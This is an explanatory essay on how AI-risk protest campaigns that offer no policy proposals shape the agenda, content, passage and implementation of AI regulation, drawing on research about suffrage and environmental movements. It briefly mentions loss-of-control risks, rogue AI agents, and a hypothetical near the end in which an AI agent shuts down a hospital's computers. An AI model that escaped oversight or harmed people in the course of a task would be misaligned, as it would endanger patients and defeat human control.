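# How grassroots AI risk advocacy without policy proposals shapes eventual regulation

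## How rules get made and where movements enter

In grassroots AI risk advocacy, citizens and campaign organisations try to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some campaigns propose a draft law, while others warn of the danger and demand action but leave the wording of the law to other people. What law results when a campaign makes people afraid of advanced AI but does not say what the law should contain?

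*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll survey from September, found that 73 per cent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. These figures leave most of a law's content undecided. Respondents who supported "independent safety standards" could have had in mind a questionnaire that companies fill in once a year or an inspector with the power to stop a product launch.

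### Campaigners, attention and the people who draft

A social movement is sustained collective action by citizens and organisations that lack routine access to power and want change. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the sociological research, define movements by their members' access to power rather than their tactics. A group that lobbies, sues or holds press conferences can belong to a movement as much as one that marches. The US Chamber of Commerce does not, because its members already have a recognised place in politics. The review also treats public opinion as separate from the movement, since opinion may affect policy on its own. Movements are rarely single actors. Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, describes coalitions whose members share some goals but compete over claims and tactics, so a movement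 may make several different demands at once.

Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue, as distinct from what they want done about it. It is easy to confuse with concern. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned computers or technology, the category nearest to AI. By September the figure in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers, had reached 1 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for government and poor leadership and 13 per cent for the cost of living. Yet when pollsters raise the subject of AI themselves, large majorities say they are worried. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its headline from a poll in which eight in ten also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human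 control a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Together, these polls tell a politician that most voters would approve of AI rules but few think of AI first when asked about the country's problems.

Policy content is the substance of a rule: whom it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what happens if they don't comply. Policy elites decide this content. They are the officials, legislators, experts, lobbyists and professional advocates who take part in drafting. "Elite" here refers to access to the drafting process, so a campaigner counts as one while taking part in drafting meetings.

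Meyer describes such people as members of a "policy monopoly", a term from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones for a network whose members accept one another as legitimate participants in a policy area. The network includes elected officials, civil servants and the leaders of established interest groups, along with some party activists and academics. Most of the time they are in a stalemate that permits only small reforms, and they can ignore proposals from outside. A shock such as a war or a reactor accident can weaken their control. A movement may then change the network's makeup: voters replace a legislator, a sitting legislator changes position, the government creates a new agency, or newcomers gain acceptance as participants.

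### Four stages of lawmaking

Amenta and colleagues divide the making of a new law into agenda setting, content, passage and implementation. This is useful because a movement can have a lot of influence at one stage and none at the next. The researchers name the decision-makers only in general terms (executives, legislators, administrators and judges), but in most democracies the work is divided roughly as follows.

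| Stage | The decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Whether to take the problem up at all | Heads of government, legislative leaders, committee chairs |
| Content | Whom the rule covers, what they must do, who checks, what failure costs | The bill's sponsor and staff, officials, expert advisers, lobbyists |
| Passage | Whether this text becomes law, and with which amendments | Legislators, then the president or governor who signs or vetoes |
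| Implementation | What companies have to do in practice | Agencies, the legislators who fund them, courts |

To see how far apart these decisions are, suppose a campaign in one American state holds rallies under the slogan that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives. The campaign has not proposed a bill and does not want to.

A newspaper then reports that an AI model gave a student usable advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The rallies make the evening news, and the chair of the state senate's technology committee calls a hearing. This is agenda setting, because the chair has decided to spend the committee's time on AI when it could have gone to broadband or data privacy. The chair has also promised a bill, but no one has started writing it.

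Two members of the chair's staff now have to write it. They settle on a rule requiring developers to test, before releasing a powerful new model, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Almost all the important details are still undecided. If "powerful" means a model that cost more than $50 million to train, the rule covers a dozen companies, and if it means more than $1 billion, it covers three. Either the developer's own employees or an outside laboratory could run the test. A model that fails might have to stay off the market, or the company might only have to publish the result. The staff call a computer scientist at the state university, the attorney general's office and lobbyists for two of the companies. They do not call the organisers of the rallies, who have said in public that thresholds are a matter for experts. One possible draft gives an outside laboratory a veto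 over release, while another has the company test its own model and file a two-page summary. Either would be an AI testing law that the chair could present as an answer to the slogan.

At the passage stage the chair needs 21 votes and has 19. Two senators with data centres in their districts will vote yes if the start date is delayed by two years and the rule exempts models that anyone can download. The chair agrees, the bill passes and the governor signs it. A rally outside the capitol that week may well help to win a vote, but it will be a vote for the amended bill.

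The state's technology department has to implement the law, but it employs no biologists, so someone has to fund those posts. The department also has to write a regulation defining an adequate test. A company may sue over the definition, and a judge may strike it down. After three years, the law might be keeping a dangerous model off the market, or it might have produced only summaries that nobody reads.

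Real states show weakness at that last stage too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group with a Chinese-led writing team, compared how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from the most capable AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, among other things.

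Real lawmaking is also less orderly than the table, and Meyer stresses that it does not follow the textbook sequence. In the invented case, policy content was still being decided during passage, when the two senators extracted the exemption, and again later, when the department defined an adequate test. It makes more sense to treat the stages as kinds of decision that can recur than as a timetable. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has its greatest influence on agenda setting, so its influence on the other three kinds of decision remains to be explained.

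### What campaigners fear and what a rule can do

AI risk campaigners mostly fear loss of control and catastrophic misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to build biological or chemical weapons or to attack the software behind essential services. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing had not ruled out that the models would help novices make such weapons. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Even after warnings about rogue AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, a Quinnipiac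 University poll in September 2026 found that 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous agents.

Anyone drafting a rule needs to know which danger it should address, and general alarm about AI does not specify one. Checking customers' identities, for example, may stop a terrorist from using a model but does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's supervision.

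Drafters can choose from five main types of rule, and can combine them. The lightest is disclosure, which requires companies to publish or report their safety plans, test results or accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls its approach "trust but verify", and argues that transparency is most useful when somebody can act on the information. It also acknowledges that mandatory disclosure may face challenges under the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech.

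A testing rule requires a company to test its models or let outsiders test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests mandatory outside audits for companies or systems above a threshold, in addition to existing disclosure duties. Whoever drafts such a rule still faces the hard question of what standard auditors should apply besides the company's own policies and existing regulations.

Licensing goes further, since the company needs permission before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a state might introduce it in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the planned run was acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance,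 as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Limits on development forbid some work outright. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, restrict research that would make the limit easy to evade, monitor the chips, and verify one another's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a similar scheme as a treaty. It would monitor training runs of 10²² calculations or more, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. That threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The paper treats a limit based on what the finished system can do as preferable, but an inspector can measure computing power before the system exists.

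Liability makes a developer pay for harm its system has caused, and the threat of paying is supposed to encourage care beforehand. Drafters can also reduce liability as a reward. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses proposals to protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits, and warns that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

Governments can also pass no law and rely on companies' promises. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into legal duties. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes supervising AI laboratories by contract. It acknowledges that a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw from the contract, restructure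 itself or move the work abroad, so lasting oversight would need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. A minister who wants to show that the government has heard the public's fears could choose anything from a voluntary pledge to a ban on large training runs.

### Three possible answers

The movement may get roughly what it wants. If frightened voters would punish politicians for passing a weak law, legislators may conclude on their own that they need a strong one.

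Another possibility is that the movement gets a rule, but whoever drafts it decides what it requires. The campaign's success at setting the agenda is then a poor predictor of how strict the law will be. Depending on the drafters, it might be severe, or it might be a symbolic rule that shows action while requiring little change from those it covers.

The movement may have little effect. Politicians may ignore it, or they may act for other reasons, such as an accident, a rival country or a request from industry, and pass the law they would have passed without the movement.

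Scholars of other movements disagree about how much movements change politics. Amenta and colleagues place Frances Fox Piven among those who think movements account for most important political change, and Theda Skocpol among those who think they seldom matter much compared with parties and institutions. They also reviewed 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009, which covered 54 movements or movement organisations. Positive influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20 and weak in 12, while three cases showed no influence and one showed a negative influence. These counts may overstate the influence of a typical movement, because more than half of the cases came from five of the largest American movement families, such as labour, Black civil rights and feminism, and smaller movements had less success. The counts also do not distinguish movements that got the law they wanted from those that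 got a law someone else wanted.

Measuring success is harder still when a campaign has no policy programme. The sociologist William Gamson judged protest groups largely by whether they won what they had asked for, so a group that asks only for action passes his test as soon as anyone acts. Amenta and colleagues prefer to ask whether the people a movement speaks for gained a benefit they would not otherwise have had. For AI risk, that benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, so the content of the rule has to serve as a proxy. To credit the movement with that content, a historian would need evidence that it changed leaders' plans, the text of proposals, the votes on passage, or how officials carried out the law. In the invented state, that means finding out whether, without the rallies, the chair would still have called the hearing and the two staff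 members would have written the same bill.

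## What counts as a campaign without a policy proposal

The organisers in the invented state had a slogan but no bill. Real campaigns are harder to classify, because a group can ask for a great deal without proposing anything an official could turn into a law. Demand specificity is the number of design choices that a campaign's demand settles. It can be pictured as a ladder with four rungs, from a bare warning to a full legal text.

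| Rung | Example of a demand | What an official still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "AI could kill us all" | Whether to make a rule, and everything in it |
| Direction | "Slow AI down" | What type of rule to make, and everything in it |
| Instrument | "No training run above 10²⁵ calculations without a licence" | Who grants the licence, on what evidence, and what a breach costs |
| Legal text | A bill with definitions, duties, inspectors and penalties | Exact wording, budgets, and whatever legislators bargain over |

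A demand's place on the ladder depends on whether a competent official with no views of their own about AI could draft the rule without making further large choices. A choice is large if the campaign might welcome one answer and denounce another. Most campaigners would care whether a developer's own staff or an outside laboratory tests a dangerous model, but few would care whether companies must report within 30 days or 45.

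Warnings and directions fail this test, and a complete bill passes it. Whether an instrument passes depends on how much detail it includes. "License AI companies" names a type of rule but fails because the official still has to choose which companies need a licence, what they must prove and who judges the proof. The demand would come close to passing if it also specified a threshold, a licensing agency and a standard of evidence. So a campaign whose demands stop at a warning or a direction has no policy proposal, and one that names an instrument without such details has part of one.

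Specificity is different from strictness. A bill that only requires companies to fill in a form once a year can specify every detail. "Shut it all down" would be extremely strict if enacted, but it gives officials little guidance on where to start.

### What "freeze AI" leaves open

The slogan of a walkout in the United States on October 20, 2026 was "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's announcement page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that the people, rather than the chief executives of technology companies, should determine the future of AI. An official drafting rules from the slogan would have to make at least five large choices.

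The official would first have to decide which systems to freeze. "AI" includes chatbots, but also software that looks for tumours on medical scans. PauseAI (2024), an international group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced systems, exempts narrow tools like the scan software. A freeze might apply only to new models, or it might also stop companies from updating the ones they already sell, even to fix security flaws.

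If the freeze covers only powerful systems, it also needs a threshold for what counts as powerful. That threshold determines how many companies the freeze affects, as it did in the invented state.

Proposed pauses also vary widely in length. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a pause of at least six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a halt that could last decades.

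Somebody also has to check that companies have stopped. The government could accept a signed declaration from each company, or track AI chips and send inspectors into data centres.

Finally, the freeze needs a condition for ending. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the walkout's aim as a pause during which the public and Congress can set guardrails, which suggests that the freeze ends once guardrails exist. Weak guardrails would meet that condition as well as strong ones. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September has a similar condition. Its pause would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

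Some local organisers were slightly more specific. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that the students wanted a national freeze and greater public oversight. "National" specifies where the freeze would apply, though an official would still have to ask whether it covers an American company that trains its models in a data centre abroad.

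Depending on the answers, Congress could pass either of two very different laws under the title "AI Freeze Act". One might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ calculations for six months, accept a letter from each chief executive as proof of compliance, and then expire. A company with no such run planned for those six months would not have to change its plans. The other law would reorganise the industry. It might forbid runs above 10²⁴ calculations, cover further training of existing models, require companies to move every large group of AI chips into inspected buildings, and stay in force until an international body lifted it.

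### Where campaign documents stand

Some AI protest campaigns oppose something without proposing an alternative, a criticism often made of AI protesters in general. Others clearly do propose one, including a campaign that has organised some of the largest marches.

The best-known document on the warning rung is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading scientists. They could all sign because signing it committed nobody to a rule. One signatory might want a ban on advanced AI while another wants only more money for safety research.

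The *Campaign Statement* from ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators about extinction risk, is one step more specific. More than 100 British parliamentarians back the statement, which asks the UK government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The word "binding" excludes voluntary pledges, but the statement leaves almost all other policy choices to the government.

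Demands on the instrument rung differ a lot in how much they leave officials to decide. Stop AI, an American group known for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, has called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, another Future of Life Institute project, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Both demands name a type of rule and its target, but officials would still face the major choice of how to define superintelligence so that an inspector could apply the definition before anyone had built it. The pause letter of 2023 was more concrete. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but did not explain how to measure "more powerful".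 It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

PauseAI has a detailed policy proposal. The October 2024 version would let companies train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. If nobody found a way to make such systems safe, the pause would be permanent. A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if its developers could expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, and a new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve both large training runs and the release of models. Its proposed ways to catch violations include chip tracking, energy monitoring, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections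 of data centres and chip factories.

That proposal answers, at least in outline, all five questions that "freeze AI" leaves open. An official would still have to decide what counts as a guarantee of safety and how to punish a country that cheats. Many companies have built models more capable than GPT-4 since 2024, so a drafter today would also need to know whether PauseAI wants those models withdrawn from sale or only wants to stop their successors.

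The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has gone as far as drafting a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, as well as any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new International Superintelligence Agency in advance, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. The draft also allots the 15 seats on the agency's executive council, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

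MIRI's draft also shows how much work it takes to turn a slogan into a rule. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then needs to establish only how much computing power they used.

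Two groups that both want a halt can disagree about what to halt, and readers can see the disagreement only when the groups give numbers. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with 100 billion parameters, and expects the model to be weaker than GPT-4. PauseAI's proposed agency could approve that run, but MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid it unless two thirds of the executive council voted for an exception.

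Even MIRI's draft treaty leaves decisions to others. Its writers say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, call many of their thresholds best guesses, and leave several technical annexes unfinished. They expect governments to negotiate and redraft the whole treaty.

A campaign can have a fully drafted bill and still use it mainly for agenda setting. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting of ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the work that leads to it, and commit the country to start negotiating an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, which means that the government did not sponsor it. Such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them little time, according to Out-Law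 News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Members often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

ControlAI fits on two rungs of the ladder because it has both a broad statement for parliamentarians to sign and a bill for them to introduce, so it makes more sense to place each document on the ladder than each organisation. *The Direct Institutional Plan* also encourages ordinary citizens to take ControlAI's case to lawmakers, civil servants and the media, and says the group is starting to use the same approach in the United States.

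What the public hears may be less specific than what a group has written. The Turkish news agency Anadolu covered PauseAI's November 2026 march through London in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. It reported placards about a stupid way to die and about it not being too late to regulate, and speakers who called on the government to prepare stricter rules. The article included the warning and the call for regulation, but not PauseAI's proposed limit of 10²⁵ calculations.

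### Demands about procedure

Pull the Plug, a British group, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, a demand that does not fit on the ladder. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public hear from experts, discuss a question and reach a conclusion, much as a jury does. In *Let People Control AI*, the group says it objects to a few American companies' undemocratic control of AI, not to the technology itself.

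Under the test, an official could use this demand to draft a law creating an assembly, after deciding how many people sit on it, who chooses the experts and what question the members must answer. The official would also have to work out what "binding" could mean, since the British parliament can repeal any law it passes. Even then, the official would know nothing about what the eventual AI rules should contain. The assembly might vote for a ban on superintelligence or for cheaper electricity near data centres.

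A procedural demand can therefore be very specific about who decides without proposing any policy. It differs from "slow down", which at least gives officials a direction. It also differs from leaving the details to experts, because Pull the Plug wants to take the decision away from the people who usually draft policy. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that the campaign was founded by Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. It adds that climate and economic campaigners have often asked for citizens' assemblies but have rarely had much success. Pull the Plug has said that it will organise an assembly itself if the government refuses, though it could not make the result binding.

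Coalitions can mix the two kinds of demand. Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together in London on February 28, 2026. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for both binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. These demands could conflict, since an assembly with real power might decide against a pause. One marcher, a musician, told Transformer's reporter that the government should license only legitimate uses of AI, which neither organisation had proposed.

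### Irreplaceable's plan

Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the October walkout, is the clearest case of a campaign that seeks public attention first and designs policy later, because it has published a timetable for both. It launched in August 2026. KQED describes its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions.

Irreplaceable demands "a say", meaning that Americans should decide how and where AI gets used; "a stake", meaning that the economy should work for everyone; and "a slowdown", meaning that the country should prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens the survival of people or the planet. Only the slowdown concerns catastrophe, and it goes further than its name suggests, since preventing a system is more than delaying it. An official would have to decide which systems pose an existential risk, and leading researchers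 disagree about that.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable from 2026 to 2030. In 2026 the organisation wants to recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. In 2027 it plans to bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations to develop a shared federal agenda. In 2028, an election year, it plans to press every politician to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown. It then wants a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days in 2029, so that binding regulations are in place by January 1, 2030.

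So Irreplaceable has set a deadline for its law but has not yet decided what the law will contain. It has not ruled out designing policy, and the 2027 agenda could be anything from a page of principles to a finished bill. Much depends on which groups take part. The plan's list of organisations for 2027 does not mention AI safety groups, although one such group, Stop the AI Race, was a partner in the walkout. A section on catastrophic risk will have to compete for attention with jobs, electricity prices and child safety, all of which have large organisations behind them.

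The plan for 2028 is odd because the coalition should have an agreed agenda by then, yet the pledge Irreplaceable proposes for candidates is still the three-part slogan. A senator could endorse "a slowdown" in October 2028 and vote the next spring for either a six-month pause that stops nobody or something close to MIRI's treaty.

Irreplaceable is attracting allies faster than it is settling details. Its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* first listed 18 partner groups, including National Nurses United, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. A later version listed 22. The page also presented the 1982 nuclear freeze rally as a model.

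### How many people turned out

On October 20, activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses, KQED reported. About two dozen stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". We can't estimate the national total from one small gathering, since a big campus may have drawn many more people, but the San Francisco turnout suggests that a long list of sites is poor evidence of a large crowd.

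AI protests in Britain have grown since 2023. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first demonstration that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office. A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen, according to Transformer. The joint march of February 2026 was the largest AI protest the country had seen. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, which could be consistent with Pull the Plug's count of 500 over the whole day, including people at the discussion afterwards.

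In September, news of AI agents hacking companies and of researchers' fears about extinction brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, Foot reports. Far fewer people joined its November 21 march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu reported a crowd in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, estimated around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI called it its largest rally yet. Mills wrote two weeks later for a small AI news site and did not say who had counted, so the higher number may be the organisers' own. Several hundred is the safer figure, with 1,000 as an upper estimate.

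The accounts of Pull the Plug's March Against the Machines on December 5 agree more closely. Mills, who names Extinction Rebellion as a joint organiser, reports hundreds of marchers. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) gives the same figure. It appeared in the newspaper Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no reason to play down its size.

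Thirty-five of those marchers had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a huge data centre that XLinks wants to build near Great Torrington. Their demand was among the easiest at the march for an official to carry out, and a minister could grant it in full without regulating any AI models.

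## What protest does to the political agenda

Researchers mostly find that social movements have more influence on whether legislators take up a problem than on whether they pass a law about it. That pattern would suit a campaign that wants only attention, but not one that hopes attention alone will lead to a strict law.

### Why influence might fade

King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, explain the pattern with a theory they call legislative logic. Each successive stage of lawmaking has stricter rules and larger consequences. In a typical American state, a single sympathetic legislator can introduce a bill. The bill then needs majorities in committee and in both houses, and then the governor's signature. An amendment to the state constitution usually needs the voters' approval too.

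A movement therefore has to persuade more people at each stage, and it may run out of money and volunteers before the last one. Legislators also have more reason to withdraw their support as a bill gets closer to passing. A legislator could please suffragists by introducing a suffrage bill, which changed no law by itself, but a senator who cast a deciding vote for one had to answer to everyone who opposed it.

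American suffragists ran into both problems. Catt and Shuler, two of the movement's leaders, counted 480 campaigns to get state legislatures to put suffrage to the voters, and 56 referendum campaigns, in their history *Women's Suffrage*. Support could vanish quickly. According to the book's Iowa chapter, available on Infoplease, the state senate voted 26 to 20 in 1872 to send a suffrage amendment to its final reading, but minutes later the final vote was 23 to 23 and the amendment failed. At least three senators had supported it only while their votes would not decide the outcome. In Minnesota, both houses passed a suffrage bill in 1870, by 33 to 13 and 12 to 9, but the governor vetoed it, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Female Suffrage Bill, 1870*.

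King and colleagues tested the theory on suffrage bills in many states. Their data appear to come from a Brigham Young University project, funded by the National Science Foundation in 1999, that set out to cover every such bill in 49 states and territories, including those that failed. They compared what suffragists did in each state and year (lobbying, campaigning, publishing, the arguments they used, whether they had an organisation there) with what the legislature did, allowing for the number of parties, endorsements and cultural change. Legislators responded to the suffragists by introducing the issue in the legislature, but differences in the movement's tactics and organisation had less effect once a bill came to a vote. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2012), in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, list lobbying as the only one of these activities with a statistically significant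 effect.

In *Signals or Mixed Signals*, Cornwall, King and colleagues later studied suffrage activists and state legislators separately. They estimated what made a state likely to have a suffrage organisation. For states that had one and where a legislator had introduced a suffrage bill, they also estimated what made the bill likely to pass one house. Activists organised where they saw an opportunity for change. Legislators were much more cautious, and responded when the suffragists looked politically powerful or when wider social change suggested a demand for reform.

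Movements may still matter when legislators vote, despite these results. The bills that reached a vote were probably those with a capable movement behind them. If almost all of these bills had strong support, comparing them would reveal little about how much that support mattered.

The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US constitution, is another test. Congress sent it to the states in 1972, but only 35 of the required 38 had ratified it by the 1982 deadline. The sociologists Sarah Soule and Brayden King compared the number of women's movement organisations in each state with the number of ratification bills that legislators introduced each year. They controlled for factors including public opinion, opposing groups and women's participation in the labour market. Walgrave and Vliegenthart report that organisations did affect the number of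 bills, but that the size of the effect depended on the strength of the Democrats.

In both cases the movement had settled the content in advance. Everyone knew what a suffrage bill would do, and Congress had fixed the amendment's wording, so a state could only accept or reject it. The studies compare influence on introducing a measure with influence on passing it. They can't show how much a movement influences the content of a rule that nobody has written yet, as with a campaign to "freeze AI".

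### Environmental protest and American law

Several studies examine American environmental law because researchers can count protests, hearings and laws over the same decades. *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) covers 1961 to 1990 and separates street protest from institutional activity (work through official channels, such as lobbying). Institutional activity significantly raised the rate of congressional hearings on the environment. Protest had no direct effect on the passage of laws. Factors that mattered for the passage of laws with a major impact included the level of air pollution and the balance of parties in Congress.

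*Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006) studied the same three decades and also found that the movement directly affected hearings but not laws. It identified two indirect routes to laws. Congress passed more environmental laws when it had paid the subject more attention, so a movement that won hearings improved the odds of a law. Protest and insider work also reinforced each other, and laws were more likely when there was a lot of both.

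In separate work, Jon Agnone, one of the three, found that protest had a direct effect on laws. Agnone estimated that each protest event raised the number of pro-environmental bills passed that year by about 2.2 per cent, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). The version published in 2007 covered 1960 to 1998 and put the figure at 1.2 per cent, according to Grist's *Where does our power originate*. For a year with 20 protests, the first estimate implies about 44 per cent more laws and the second about 24 per cent. The joint study found no direct effect. Since all three results come from one researcher's data, the estimated effect of protest on laws must depend heavily on the years covered and the statistical model.

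Parties and elections mattered more than any one protest. In the 2004 estimates, a bill's chances were 75 per cent better when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and more than 200 per cent better in an election year. By simple addition, it would take about 34 protests in a year to match the effect of Democratic control. *Friends or Foes*, a study of more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996, found that bills did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was near the middle of Congress, so a movement's most committed ally may be the wrong person to introduce its bill.

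Amenta and colleagues cite five studies for the claim that protest has its greatest influence at the agenda-setting stage, though "protest" only loosely describes what those studies measured. Judging by Walgrave and Vliegenthart's summaries, only one of the five found more hearings when there were more protest events, and it dealt with rights issues such as abortion and disability. The other four attribute influence to lobbying, the number and size of organisations, or institutional activity. Johnson and colleagues' published results, which are not among the five, do link environmental protests to hearings. Still, most of the American evidence is about movements with offices and staff, so it does not show that a walkout alone will put AI on the agenda.

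### Week by week in Belgium

Walgrave and Vliegenthart's study is the best evidence on street protest. It covers 3,839 demonstrations in Belgium from 1993 to 2000, recorded in police archives and two newspapers. The researchers sorted the demonstrations into 25 issues, such as education, defence and justice. They sorted news stories the same way, along with about 10,500 parliamentary questions, 5,000 government decisions and 1,200 laws.

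They then asked whether demonstrations about an issue in one week led politicians to pay it more attention the next. They controlled for how much attention politicians were already paying to the issue, how prominent it was in the parties' election manifestos, and how widely attention was spread across issues. For laws, which take longer, they used monthly data and looked back over the previous three months.

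Each extra demonstration increased the number of times ministers dealt with the issue the following week by 0.7 per cent. This direct effect is tiny, since an average issue came up at the weekly ministerial meeting about twice every three weeks and it would therefore take roughly 200 demonstrations to add one item to the agenda. Demonstrations also had an indirect effect through the media. Larger demonstrations got more coverage, which was followed by more questions in parliament and more government decisions.

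The number of laws on an issue rose with the average size of demonstrations about it, but not with the number of demonstrations. When the average demonstration grew by 1,000 people, the number of laws rose by about 0.9 per cent. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that bigger protests can't reduce the number of laws. The effect would not be statistically significant under the more usual two-tailed test.

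In Belgium, the influence of protest did not fade at the later stages as it had in the United States. Protest had the least effect on parliamentary questions, which take a politician almost no effort to ask. The researchers explain that the Belgian government controls lawmaking, so protesters address it directly and parliament matters less. The fading found in American studies may be partly due to American institutions, so a British campaign should be careful about relying on it.

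One extra demonstration increased parliamentary questions by 12.6 per cent on issues such as the environment, peace and nuclear energy, but made no significant difference on other issues. Walgrave and Vliegenthart think this is because the movements behind the first group of issues were outsiders. Trade unions already had seats on advisory bodies, so politicians learned little from their marches. AI protesters are outsiders too, which gives them some reason for hope, but their marches are small. The average Belgian demonstration drew about 1,050 people, in a country of around ten million. PauseAI's march in London in November 2026 drew about 1,000, even on the highest estimate.

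The study also counts political attention whether or not it favors the protesters, so a law that weakened pollution limits would count as a response to an environmental march. Walgrave and Vliegenthart acknowledge that a movement can push politicians to deal with its issue and get the opposite of what it wanted.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, campaigners march that Saturday, and a committee announces a hearing the following Wednesday. The committee may have been responding to the shutdown rather than the march. Growing public worry can mislead researchers in the same way over a longer period, because it both leads people to protest and persuades politicians that the issue can win votes.

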